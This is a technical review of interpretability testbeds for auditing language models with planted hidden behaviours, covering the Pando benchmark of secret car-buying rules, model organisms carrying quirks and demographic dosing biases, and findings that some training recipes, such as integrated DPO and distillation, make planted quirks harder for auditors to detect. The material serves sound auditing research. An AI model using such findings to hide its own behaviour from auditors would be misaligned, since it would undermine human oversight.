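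Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Attribution patching and RelP each need only two forward passes and one backward pass.

*Pando* uses the modified backward pass without a second input. It starts from the difference between the model's scores for yes and no, traces relevance back to the words of the input, and adds up the relevance of the words in each field. For one model whose rule was to buy any used car, the relevance scores for a used BMW were 7.85 for condition, 6.82 for price and 4.80 for year, down to 0.91 for colour. Condition, the correct field, leads only narrowly on this one car, but the agent also gets the average over all ten cars.

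### Accuracy and field recovery by depth

*Pando* measures field recovery with F1, which compares the fields in the agent's rule with those that affect the model's answers. These are the results for models trained without explanations, in per cent, with 60 models at each depth:

| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with relevance patching | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 |
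| Accuracy with examples alone | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| Lead in accuracy (points) | 2.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Field F1 with relevance patching | 98.6 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 56.7 |
| Field F1 with examples alone | 92.5 | 75.5 | 44.5 | 34.0 |
| Lead in field F1 (points) | 6.1 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 22.7 |

Relevance patching improves accuracy most at depths 2 and 3, and the improvement shrinks at greater depths. Its lead as measured by fields almost quadruples by depth 3 and then holds steady.

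The two measures diverge because the agent has too few examples. A depth-4 tree has 16 leaves, so with ten cars at least six leaves have no example. An agent that knew all four fields would still have to guess the answers at those leaves and most of the thresholds. Low accuracy at depth 4 is therefore partly a result of the test's design. Copying the answer of the most similar example scores 59.0% at this depth, which is higher than GPT-5.1 with examples alone and comes within two points of relevance patching.

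Field F1 needs some care too, because the lead in points can grow just by the baseline getting worse. The share of the gap closed, with a perfect score as the ceiling, corrects for this:

| Share of the gap closed | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Field F1 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Both measures now decline, but field recovery starts much higher. The depth-1 figures are unreliable because the gaps there are below 10 points. If failure means a share below 0.3, relevance patching fails at depth 3 on accuracy but at no tested depth on field recovery. The method's advantage grows, shrinks or peaks at intermediate depths, depending on the measure.

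At depth 4, about 81% of the fields that agents named with relevance patching were correct, but they named only 46% of the fields that mattered. With examples alone, the figures were 50% and 28%, and naming fields at random would be right about 40% of the time. These scores suggest that if an auditor finds a forbidden field with relevance patching, the model probably uses it, but the model may also use forbidden fields that the method misses.

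The model's own explanations made little difference to relevance patching, which averaged 79.7% without them, 79.4% when they were truthful and 78.7% when they were false. The number of examples mattered more. Relevance patching led the baseline by about 10 points with only three examples, and the lead narrowed as examples were added. In this test, it mainly makes up for missing examples. An investigator who could choose the inputs might get much the same benefit by changing one field at a time, which *Pando* doesn't allow.

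### Why the other methods added almost nothing

On the models without explanations, the baseline averaged 75.0%, the best SAE method 74.9%, the logit lens 74.6% and circuit tracing 73.3%. Circuit tracing follows contributions from feature to feature through the network and draws them as a graph. Other ways of selecting SAE features did no better.

To find the reason, the team examined the scores that each method gives to individual fields. For 80 car-purchase models and the five two-valued fields, it calculated how much of the variation in those scores depends on the field's identity, on its value, and on whether the rule uses it.

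| Method | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 2% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0.2% | 2% |
| SAE, favouring rare features | 33% | 2% | 0.2% |
| SAE, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

With the SAE method that favours rare features, descriptions of the active features mentioned the car's condition about 123 times when the rule used condition and 110 times when it didn't. They never mentioned colour, whether or not the rule used it. With relevance patching, the average score for colour was 10.0 when the rule used colour and 1.8 when it didn't. *Pando* concludes that most of the methods reflect what the input is about, which the agent can already read, while gradients show what the model does with it.

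However, the comparison favours gradients because they measure almost exactly what is being tested. A field belongs to the rule if changing it can change the answer, and a gradient measures how strongly the answer responds to a field. A test of whether a model had inferred something absent from its input might favour SAEs.

The SAE scores also depend on the text descriptions of the features, so a feature that tracked the decision would get no credit if its description didn't mention the field. The SAEs were trained on the original Gemma model, not the fine-tuned ones. In a recap of *Pando*, one of the researchers says they didn't adapt the tools mainly because of cost, and also worried that training SAEs on the car data would in effect reveal extra examples. When they mixed general text into the fine-tuning to keep the models closer to the original, the SAEs and the logit lens still stayed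 near the baseline.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) later found a similar weakness in behaviours that nobody had planted. They looked for odd responses from ordinary language models and edited the prompts to find the causes. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one of 30. They then had an agent predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with a tool that reads activations.

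None of the three tools, which included an SAE, improved on the transcript alone. Their outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. One tool describes activations in plain English, and a judge found an explicit causal statement in its outputs for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient methods, so their results don't show whether relevance patching would have done better.

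### An automated search for a better method

*Pando* tested how much room for improvement remained by giving the benchmark to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent tried 78 variants in about 25 hours, for roughly $600. It started with plain gradients plus the model's own continuation of "because" and switched to relevance patching within five minutes.

Compared with relevance patching alone, the final version raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.7% on the car-purchase models and from 79.2% to 80.6% on the other scenarios. Both differences are within the margin of error. Field F1 rose more clearly, from 80.1 to 85.0 on the car-purchase models and from 77.5 to 80.5 on the others. More than 45 variants failed, including those using SAEs, attention weights and linear probes. On synthetic activations, however, the same kind of search had made SAEs perform as well as probes trained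 on the correct labels.

Most of the improvements changed how GPT-5.1 received the evidence. In the most important one, a program used the fields with the highest relevance to compile a list of simple candidate rules, each with its accuracy on the ten examples. Some of the gain may also have come from explanations given by the model under study. According to the recap of *Pando*, even models trained without explanations sometimes gave relevant information when prompted to explain an answer. At depth 1, asking the model for a reason scored 97.0%, slightly above relevance patching.

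A depth-3 example suggests that errors can come from the agent reading the evidence. The rule used drivetrain, horsepower and colour, and relevance patching gave these three fields the highest average relevance. The agent, GPT-5.1, had instructions to start with a simple rule. It answered that the model outputs yes for white cars with front-wheel drive, which left out horsepower and scored 75%. If accuracy were the only measure, this error would count against relevance patching.

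### Limits of the testbed

*Pando* lists this dependence on the reading agent among the benchmark's limits, and it also makes individual results noisy. *How to train your model organism* ran the relevance-patching agent five times on one depth-3 model. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and the agent proposed a different rule almost every time. On a depth-1 model, all five runs scored 100%. The noise largely averages out over 60 models per depth, but a single run on a single deep rule is weak evidence about the method.

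The other limits concern the models and the task. All 720 models are fine-tuned from one small language model by training only a small set of added weights. The agents cannot choose their examples. Each relevant field appears in the input as a few identifiable words, so its gradients are easy to add up. In a realistic audit, the deciding factor might be something the model infers from a whole conversation, with no particular words to score. For this reason, the recap of *Pando* gives more weight to the negative results than to the positive ones, and recommends the benchmark mainly as a check that a method should pass before anyone relies on it in a real audit.

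Depth is also an imperfect measure of complexity. *How to train your model organism* retrained 80 of the models by another method and found that the originals had lost more of their general chat ability as the rules got deeper, from about 10% at depth 1 to 20% at depth 4. Part of any decline along the series could therefore come from this damage rather than from the added complexity.

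## How the training recipe changes what can be read

The recipe for planting a behaviour can affect an interpretability method's results as much as the behaviour itself. Two copies of a small language model, OLMo-2-1B, were fine-tuned in different ways to bring up submarines when the conversation turns to military matters. One does so in 80.5% of its replies and the other in 75.2%, so a user would struggle to tell them apart. But when a researcher subtracts the original model's activations from each copy's and applies the logit lens to the difference, words related to submarines get 3.4% of the probability for the first copy and 68.7% for the second.

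Most recipes combine a few techniques. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, usually by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Synthetic documents are invented texts, such as articles and advertisements, that treat a new fact or habit as real, and the model trains on them as ordinary text. Data mixing dilutes the special examples with unrelated ones. In distillation, one model (the student) learns from responses written by another (the teacher).

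### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

When every training example concerns the same subject, fine-tuning leaves a mark that is easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. For each of the first five positions in a passage, they took the middle layer and averaged

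*δ* = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original

Even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning, *δ* usually revealed the fine-tuning's subject. The team translated *δ* into words and also added it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. Training on sequences of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. With *δ* added, that model's joke about a barista and a quantum physicist began with "a cozy cat coffee".

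An investigating agent with these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If all the fine-tuning examples are about cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting towards cakes in every context. When they removed this constant shift, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as expected if they had overfitted.

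In a testbed, a method could use the trace as a shortcut, scoring well by detecting that the training data was about cakes, without finding how the model stores the false facts or when it uses them.

### Seven recipes for the same quirk

*The Model Organism Lottery*, released in July 2026, measured how much the training recipe matters when the resulting behaviour is equally strong. The team trained three harmless quirks into OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, two models of about a billion parameters each: false facts about baking (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), a preference for Italian food, and the submarine habit.

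Six of the seven recipes fine-tune a finished model on example conversations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, adds the quirk during the model's original preference training. For OLMo, the team repeated that stage with about 378,000 preference pairs, less than 2.5% of them related to the quirk. For Gemma, they added a similar stage to the finished model. They built 61 models, plus 96 students, each distilled from a teacher of the other architecture.

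The team adjusted the learning rate and the number of examples until each version of a quirk appeared about equally often. In OLMo, the quirks appeared on average in 28% of relevant replies for baking, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines, which the original model already mentioned in 21% of military replies. On unrelated prompts, the trained models showed their quirks only 0.14% of the time. An investigator who read only ordinary outputs almost never guessed the quirk, except in the submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so the team left those models out of the main results.

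However, recipes that produce the same behaviour can require different amounts of training. Without mixing, training OLMo to prefer Italian food took 224 synthetic documents or 2,560 preference pairs. Each recipe combines data, objective and amount, so the study cannot fully separate their effects.

The team then applied four methods, giving each the original model for comparison in the main tests. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Steering adds the activation difference to the model while it writes. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both turn the difference into a list of words, but the Jacobian lens also corrects for changes in how the model stores information from layer to layer.

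With activation oracles, an investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average across the trained models, but in only 10.8% for integrated DPO. Distillation reduced the average to 16.3%, and the result depended heavily on how the teacher had learned the quirk:

| Teacher's recipe | Accuracy on its students |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 28.9% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| DPO on the finished model | 6.0% |
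| Integrated DPO | 4.8% |

The team suggests that a student is trained on examples of the quirk only in its teacher's normal style of writing, so it doesn't inherit the oddities of the original training data. Distillation does not always hide a quirk, though. Students whose teachers had the quirk only in their instructions were among the easier ones to read, although some of these students also showed the quirk in unrelated conversations.

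Steering gave a similar picture, with integrated DPO at or near the bottom for every quirk. The logit lens did not. This table gives the share of probability that it assigned to quirk-related words in OLMo, taking the best of three layers:

| Recipe | Baking | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
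| Conversations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | excluded |

Each quirk was most readable under a different recipe. Many of the small values are probably noise. The team estimated the noise by scoring models for quirks the models did not have. The Jacobian lens broadly agreed with the logit lens, partly because the two are identical at the last layer.

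Changing the training recipe between steps of a series could make a method appear to fail as complexity grows, even though the behaviour stays the same. In the submarine column, for example, the reading would fall from 68.7% to 9.5% to 3.4% if the builder used unmixed conversations for the first step, mixed DPO for the second and integrated DPO for the third.

Regenerating the submarine training data with a language model made the quirk harder to read at the same strength. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which recipe was most readable. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but the team tested this only on the baking models, whose scores were mostly too low to vary much.

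SAEs are missing from the main results because they detected so little. On general prompts, only one of twelve Gemma models scored above the noise.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Two models can show a quirk equally often and still differ in their other behavior. Arcadia Alignment's informal research note, *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, argues that the field needs model organisms that are much more natural. *How to train your model organism*, published in October 2026, cites the note's finding that many released organisms have become worse at following instructions, and proposes three criteria for a good model organism.

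The first is that the model shows the planted behaviour reliably, and only when the trigger is present. The second is that it keeps its general abilities, which the team measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades chat replies. The third is that its outputs and activations still look natural. To score the naturalness of its reasoning, a judge reads solutions to maths problems and guesses whether each came from the fine-tuned model or the original:

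naturalness = 2 × (1 − judge's accuracy)

with a maximum of 1. If the judge can only guess, naturalness is 1, and if the judge is always right, it is 0.

The team applied these criteria to 80 of the *Pando* models with hidden car-buying rules, then retrained on the same rules with DPO. Before retraining, chat quality averaged 85.7% of the original model's and naturalness averaged 46.7%. This naturalness score means that the judge was right about 77% of the time. After retraining, chat quality averaged about 94% and naturalness about 88%. The activation traces that Minder and colleagues describe were almost absent before and after retraining.

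The retraining recipe varied between models. The default DPO settings were enough for all 20 rules at depth 1 but for only 7 of the 20 at depth 4. For the other 13, the team had to use a higher learning rate, a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, or both. Training every network to the same accuracy can easily introduce this kind of drift, with the recipe moving further from the default as complexity increases.

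The team then ran nine methods for recovering the rules, including two baselines, on both versions of each model. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in the measures of ability and naturalness accounted for 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond what depth explained. Circuit tracing showed a weaker link that could disappear when the team left out a single model, and none of the other seven methods showed a reliable link.

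The improvement is visible in one depth-3 rule whose answer depended mainly on the car's brand. In six cases where the model rejected a BMW, words for the brand appeared 13 times among the logit lens's top ten candidates before retraining and 64 times afterwards. Four out of five attempts produced a rule based only on price before retraining, whereas four out of five included the brand afterwards. The team chose this case to illustrate the link, so it doesn't show how often retraining helps.

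### Does mixing in ordinary data help?

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace of narrow fine-tuning, though some models then learned the planted behaviour less well. *The Model Organism Lottery* later reported eight comparisons on OLMo, with much less encouraging results. Mixing made quirks clearly harder for activation oracles to detect in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

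Mixing can also leave its own trace. In *How to train your model organism*, adding chat data made the reasoning of a new set of medical models less natural in all six comparisons. The models had copied the style of the added data. For example, 11.1% of their maths solutions were written as bullet lists, compared with 1.5% of the original model's.

The same study checked three of the *Pando* models trained with general web text mixed in. They had lost about 37% of their chat quality, more than twice the loss in models without mixing. The judge recognised their reasoning at least 96% of the time. Mixing is therefore not a safe default, but it is worth trying when a test has found a trace to remove.

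### Effective complexity

The *Pando* models also raised a puzzle about the complexity variable. Among the original 80, the rules were easier to recover from models with better general knowledge and chat quality, even after allowing for depth. The same was true for the baseline agent, which saw only ten cars with the model's answers. Those answers follow the rule whether or not the model has lost its general knowledge, so these qualities could not have helped the baseline agent. The pattern therefore may not mean that models with these qualities are easier to interpret.

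The explanation is effective complexity, which is how hard a rule is rather than how deep its tree is. Because the leaves get random answers, some of a tree's tests make no difference, as in the depth-2 rules that a single field decides. One depth-3 rule reduced to buying any used car, and all nine ways of recovering it worked perfectly. Another depth-3 rule depended on brand, seats and price, and average accuracy was 63%.

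To measure this, the team found the single-field rule that came closest to each tree on 100 cars:

| Depth | Average accuracy of the best single-field rule | Trees it matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 |

The averages are nearly the same at depths 2 and 3, but the mix of rules differs. Leaving out the exact matches, the best single-field rule averages about 66% at depth 2 and 78% at depth 3. The depth-2 set therefore combines ten trivial rules with ten that are harder to approximate than a typical depth-3 rule, so a method's average score at depth 2 may not describe either group well.

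Simpler rules are easier to recover, and planting them damages the model less, so general ability would correlate with recovery even if neither affected the other. When the team controlled for single-field accuracy, none of the links between general ability and recovery remained reliable. Differences between rules can't explain the before-and-after result for the logit lens, because each comparison uses the same rule twice.

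The team acknowledges that single-field accuracy is only a rough measure. Two rules can be equally hard to approximate with one field even if one rule needs two fields and the other needs four. A builder who knows the full tree can also count the fields that ever change the answer, or calculate the accuracy of the best two-field rule.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

*The Model Organism Lottery* concludes that more realistic training often makes a quirk harder to read. *How to train your model organism* reports that a quirk is easier to read in models that stay closer to the original. The second finding is based partly on 19 of the OLMo models from the first paper. Within each quirk, the models' general knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the amount of quirk-related vocabulary the logit lens found.

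The papers define realism differently, and a model can meet either definition without meeting the other. The *Lottery* considers a model realistic if it acquired its quirk as it might in normal training, among a great deal of unrelated data. The later paper looks only at the finished model, which should be about as capable and natural as the original, however it got its quirk.

They also use different readings. The main *Lottery* results compare each model with its original, while the correlation of 0.76 comes from applying the logit lens to the fine-tuned model alone. When the original was available for comparison, the correlation was only 0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Activation oracles showed no reliable link with general knowledge in either setting.

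The submarine models show both patterns. The later paper measured their general knowledge, and the logit-lens readings come from the *Lottery*:

| Recipe | General knowledge (original: 38.6%) | Logit lens, compared with the original | Logit lens, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 42.8% | 3.4% | 0.08% |
| DPO, mixed | 38.4% | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| DPO, unmixed | 38.4% | 20.8% | 0.05% |
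| Conversations, mixed | 35.6% | 16.2% | 0.02% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 37.8% | 68.7% | 0.02% |

Integrated DPO ranks last in one column and first in the other. A plausible reason is that subtracting the original model's activations leaves only what the training changed, so a recipe that shifts the activations more is easier to detect. Without the subtraction, the result also depends on how cleanly the model's activations translate into words, and a damaged model's activations may translate less cleanly.

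The readings in the last column are so small that they may not reflect the quirk at all. *Lottery* judged such readings, at the layer where they were highest, to be no better than noise. In the later paper's version of the test, the DPO models' advantage came largely from the fragment "/sub", which could as easily belong to a file path as to a submarine. Running the same test on the original model, which has no planted quirk, would show whether the lens is detecting the quirk or just similarity to the original.

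The correlation also mostly reflects the difference between DPO and supervised fine-tuning. In a random pair with one model of each kind, the DPO model had better general knowledge with probability 0.90 and a stronger logit-lens reading with probability 0.96. Nineteen models are probably too few to separate the effect of knowledge from that of the recipe.

The medical models provide larger samples, and their correlations differ in sign. The team planted three demographic biases in Llama-3.1-8B, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients, and kept the 163 versions that showed their bias strongly enough. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in those with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among models biased by the patient's gender, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (correlation −0.40).

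There is fairly good evidence, at least for small models and harmless quirks, that gradual, diluted training hides a quirk from comparison-based methods, but only weak evidence that healthier models are easier to read in general. A builder can't tell from either finding which recipe gives the "true" readability of a behaviour, so the recipe has to be part of the experimental design.

### A checklist for the builder

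- Use the same recipe at every step, including the objective, the source of the examples, the amount of training and the share of unrelated data. If the hardest rules need stronger settings, use those settings for the easy rules too, or train a few easy rules both ways to see how much the settings matter.
- Match the behaviour on new prompts. The *Lottery*'s margin of 6 percentage points is a reasonable target. Measure how often the behaviour appears without its trigger, and check that an investigator who reads only ordinary outputs cannot guess it.
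- For planted rules, record effective complexity as well as depth. Replace rules that reduce to a simpler one, or spread them evenly across the steps.
- Test general knowledge and chat quality at every step, and compare them with the original model's. If they fall along the series, one remedy is to average the weights, using *q* × fine-tuned + (1 − *q*) × original. In one medical model, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as before, but fell below the team's threshold at 0.6. Many averaged models fail this way, so test the behaviour again afterwards. Only 58 of 315 averaged medical models showed their bias strongly enough, compared with 34 of 72 trained with DPO alone.
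- Check naturalness in both text and activations. A judge should find it about equally hard at every step to tell the model's reasoning from the original's, and the activation difference on unrelated text should not reveal the subject of the training data.
- Report each method's results with and without access to the original model. Run the same tests on the original and on models with a different quirk, to show how high a score can be when there is nothing to find.
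- Repeat the series with a second recipe that differs as much as possible from the first. Distillation from a DPO-trained teacher is a cheap choice, and it produced some of the hardest models to read in the *Lottery*. If a method declines at the same step under both recipes, complexity is the likelier cause. If it declines under only one, look for the cause in that recipe first.

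## Whether a testbed result holds for real models

Even a decline that appears under two training recipes is only a result about the testbed. Extending a testbed result to a commercial language model takes a further argument, which differs depending on whether the method failed or succeeded on the testbed.

### What a failure shows

The usual argument is that the testbed is an easy case. SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and an experimenter can generate activations that fit this assumption exactly. Real activations probably contain the same kind of structure, along with much else that nobody planned. If an SAE can't recover the features in the artificial case, it is very unlikely to recover those in a real model.

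This argument is sound under three conditions. First, the method's assumptions have to hold in the testbed, since otherwise the experiment only shows that the method was unsuited to it. Second, the experimenter has to run the method well. Automated tuning brought SAEs level with linear probes on SynthSAEBench, so the earlier results did not show the limit of what SAEs can do. The third condition, which is the least certain to hold, is that the real model is at least as hard as the testbed in every respect that affects the method.

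Artificial activations often give features random directions, which can make them harder or easier to separate than features in a trained network. Training can arrange features to reduce interference. In the toy model of superposition, five features in two dimensions settled into a pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. Among five random directions in a plane, the closest two are only about 14° apart on average, and a method could easily mistake them for one feature. Training can also put features that never occur together close to each other, where the overlap does no harm. But real networks may place related features close together, which would make them harder to separate.

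Tiny trained networks can be unusually hard to interpret too. AlgZoo's 432-parameter network has fewer neurons than ARC's hand-built solution to the same task, so it can't give every quantity its own neuron. A larger network might spread the same computation across more neurons. Olah's account of why weak models are messy supports this. A method's failure on AlgZoo is therefore good evidence about how it handles tightly compressed networks, but not necessarily about how it handles large ones.

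An experimenter can check whether a failure depends on a suspect property by relaxing only that property and running the method again. They could spread the directions more evenly to test random placement, or train a wider network on the same task to test compression. If the method still fails, the easy-case argument becomes stronger.

### Are real neurons as mixed as the models suggest?

Two findings challenge the assumption behind many testbeds that superposition makes single neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable, and estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November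 2026), Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

Cammarata's estimate and the Anthropic finding are different measurements. A neuron that responds to both legal contracts and baseball scores has two main jobs, so it would count against Cammarata's estimate. But few passages involve both subjects, so the neuron would seldom contribute both concepts at once. The toy model of superposition predicts neurons of this kind, because features can share space only if they rarely occur together. The Anthropic finding is therefore compatible with superposition. Cammarata's estimate is harder to reconcile with a testbed in which every neuron mixes many features, though the estimate comes from a single model.

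Neither finding settles what artificial activations should look like. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. A transformer's basic design doesn't favour any axis of the residual stream, so features could point in any direction there, even if they line up with individual neurons elsewhere in the network. The network applies an activation function to each neuron separately, which can encourage that alignment.

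A testbed could vary this alignment, from each feature having its own neuron to features pointing in random directions. Experimenters would then need to include reading the neurons directly as a baseline. This baseline should match any SAE when each feature has its own neuron, and experimenters could find the point at which an SAE starts to improve on it.

### What a success shows

A method's success on a testbed shows only that it can handle the kinds of complexity the experimenter built in. SynthSAEBench tested SAEs on features with overlap, correlation and hierarchy, but every feature was a single direction with a varying strength. Real networks may represent some features as curves or surfaces, known as feature manifolds. The days of the week, for example, could lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

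Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how such features might mislead an SAE. They treat training as a decision about how to divide a fixed number of latents among the features. If feature *i* appears with frequency *pᵢ* and receives *nᵢ* latents, the total loss is

loss = Σ *pᵢ* *L*(*nᵢ*)

where *L* is the loss on that feature alone. A feature with a single direction needs one latent, and a second adds nothing. A circle can absorb many more. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. An SAE might therefore spend its latents on dividing up a common circle more finely instead of finding rarer features.

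Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as *i*^−(1+*α*), and the loss on each feature falls as *n*^−*β*, where *n* is the number of latents assigned to it. If *β* is larger than *α*, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents *N*. If *β* is smaller, the number of features found grows only as *N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*)). With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, yet an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

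Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a *β* of about 0.05, which is low enough to cause this behavior. But when they let the strength of the feature vary, which they consider more realistic, SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension.

The evidence on *α* is weaker. The suggested value of 0.5 to 0.7 is based on how fast firing frequencies fall from common to rare latents in SAEs trained on Gemma models. But in the paper's own formula, frequency falls with an exponent of 1 + *α*. The measured exponents, 0.57 and 0.74, would therefore make *α* negative, and larger SAEs would keep finding new features. This conclusion also assumes that each latent matches one feature.

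A series could increase complexity by raising the number or dimension of manifolds. Until someone runs such a test, a high score on single directions is weak evidence that a method works on curved features.

### Success where there is nothing to find

A flexible method can also succeed on a network that doesn't contain the algorithm. To show that a network runs a given algorithm, researchers often look for a mapping between its activations and the algorithm's variables. They then test the mapping with interchange interventions, which translate each change in a variable back into activations. Most studies allow only linear mappings.

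In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without that restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough mapping can fit any network to any algorithm. They also fitted mappings to randomly initialised language models, using the recipient-naming task from the RelP tests, and got a perfect fit even though the models could not do the task.

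This is possible because even a random network usually produces a different activation for each input. A flexible mapping can memorise which activation belongs to which input, then compute the algorithm's variables from the input. To translate a change in those variables back into the network, it only has to find an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The mapping therefore does all the algorithm's computation.

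As a control, the experimenter can fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network with the same architecture. Only the margin by which the trained network scores higher is evidence for the method. The experimenter should choose several levels of flexibility for the mapping in advance and report the margin at each, since a linear mapping may miss real structure and an unrestricted one will always fit.

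Testbeds allow a stricter control because they can supply a trained network known to use a different algorithm. For example, some of Wang and Murfet's bracket networks check nesting, while others only count. If a mapping fits the nesting algorithm to a network that only counts, the mapping is too flexible to be evidence about either kind of network.

### Real models that grow more complex in training

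Checkpoints saved during training are a series of real models whose complexity changes under realistic conditions, but nobody knows what each one should contain. Comparing features between checkpoints is also difficult, because separately trained SAEs have their latents in different orders and may learn different ones.

A crosscoder avoids this problem. It is an SAE trained on several checkpoints at once, in which each latent has one coefficient per input but a separate direction for each checkpoint. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layers of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three open language models with about a billion parameters each. They then tested subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's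 preference for the correct verb, and calculated

relative effect at one checkpoint = |effect at that checkpoint| / sum of |effects| at all checkpoints

They compared Pythia after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. The relative effect of a latent for the word fragment "-ans" fell from 0.53 to 0.33 to 0.15, while that of a latent for prepositions rose from 0.00 to 0.01 to 0.99. In general, detectors for particular word fragments gave way to detectors for grammatical categories. Accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but important new features continued to appear. In BLOOM, accuracy was similar after 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but several languages shared more of their most important features at the later point, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

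These results fit the idea that stronger models have clearer concepts. But Bayazit and colleagues named the features by reading example sentences, and generally found features from early checkpoints harder to interpret. Early models may have confused concepts, or the crosscoder may represent early checkpoints less well. The second explanation is plausible because crosscoders that spanned larger differences in training had more dead latents and slightly worse reconstruction. Without a list of correct features, the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

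Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate SAE at each of seven checkpoints, on four layers of both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched latents between checkpoints by whether they fired on the same text. They counted a latent as persistent if its chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. Only 51 latents in the smaller model and 49 in the larger met this standard.

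Most of these latents (37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49) were present after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The definition explains part of this. The six checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, so a latent that first appears after step 40,000 can't cover four of them. Stecher and colleagues also report that all the latents present at every checkpoint had appeared by step 1,000, which is true by definition. Survival rates in the smaller model are better evidence. Of the latents present at step 1,000, 43% of those with the broadest firing patterns lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest.

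The team then removed whole groups of latents from all four layers at once and measured the increase in the model's loss, in nats:

| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similar place in the hierarchy, but less persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In the larger model, the persistent latents clearly matter most, but in the smaller one, the confidence intervals for the top two rows overlap. The bottom row also changes between models. At 410 million parameters, latents at the bottom of the hierarchy matter more than the less persistent ones above them, so a high place in the hierarchy isn't enough to make a latent important.

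The most important latents were also the least readable. Of the 51 persistent latents in Pythia-160M, 32 had reasonably clear meanings, such as words that open a sentence, and removing all 32 raised the loss by 0.001. Removing the other 19, many of which responded to fragments such as Unicode replacement characters, raised it by 0.91, though this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.06 to 2.55). Even so, scoring methods by how readable their features are could favor methods that find the least important features.

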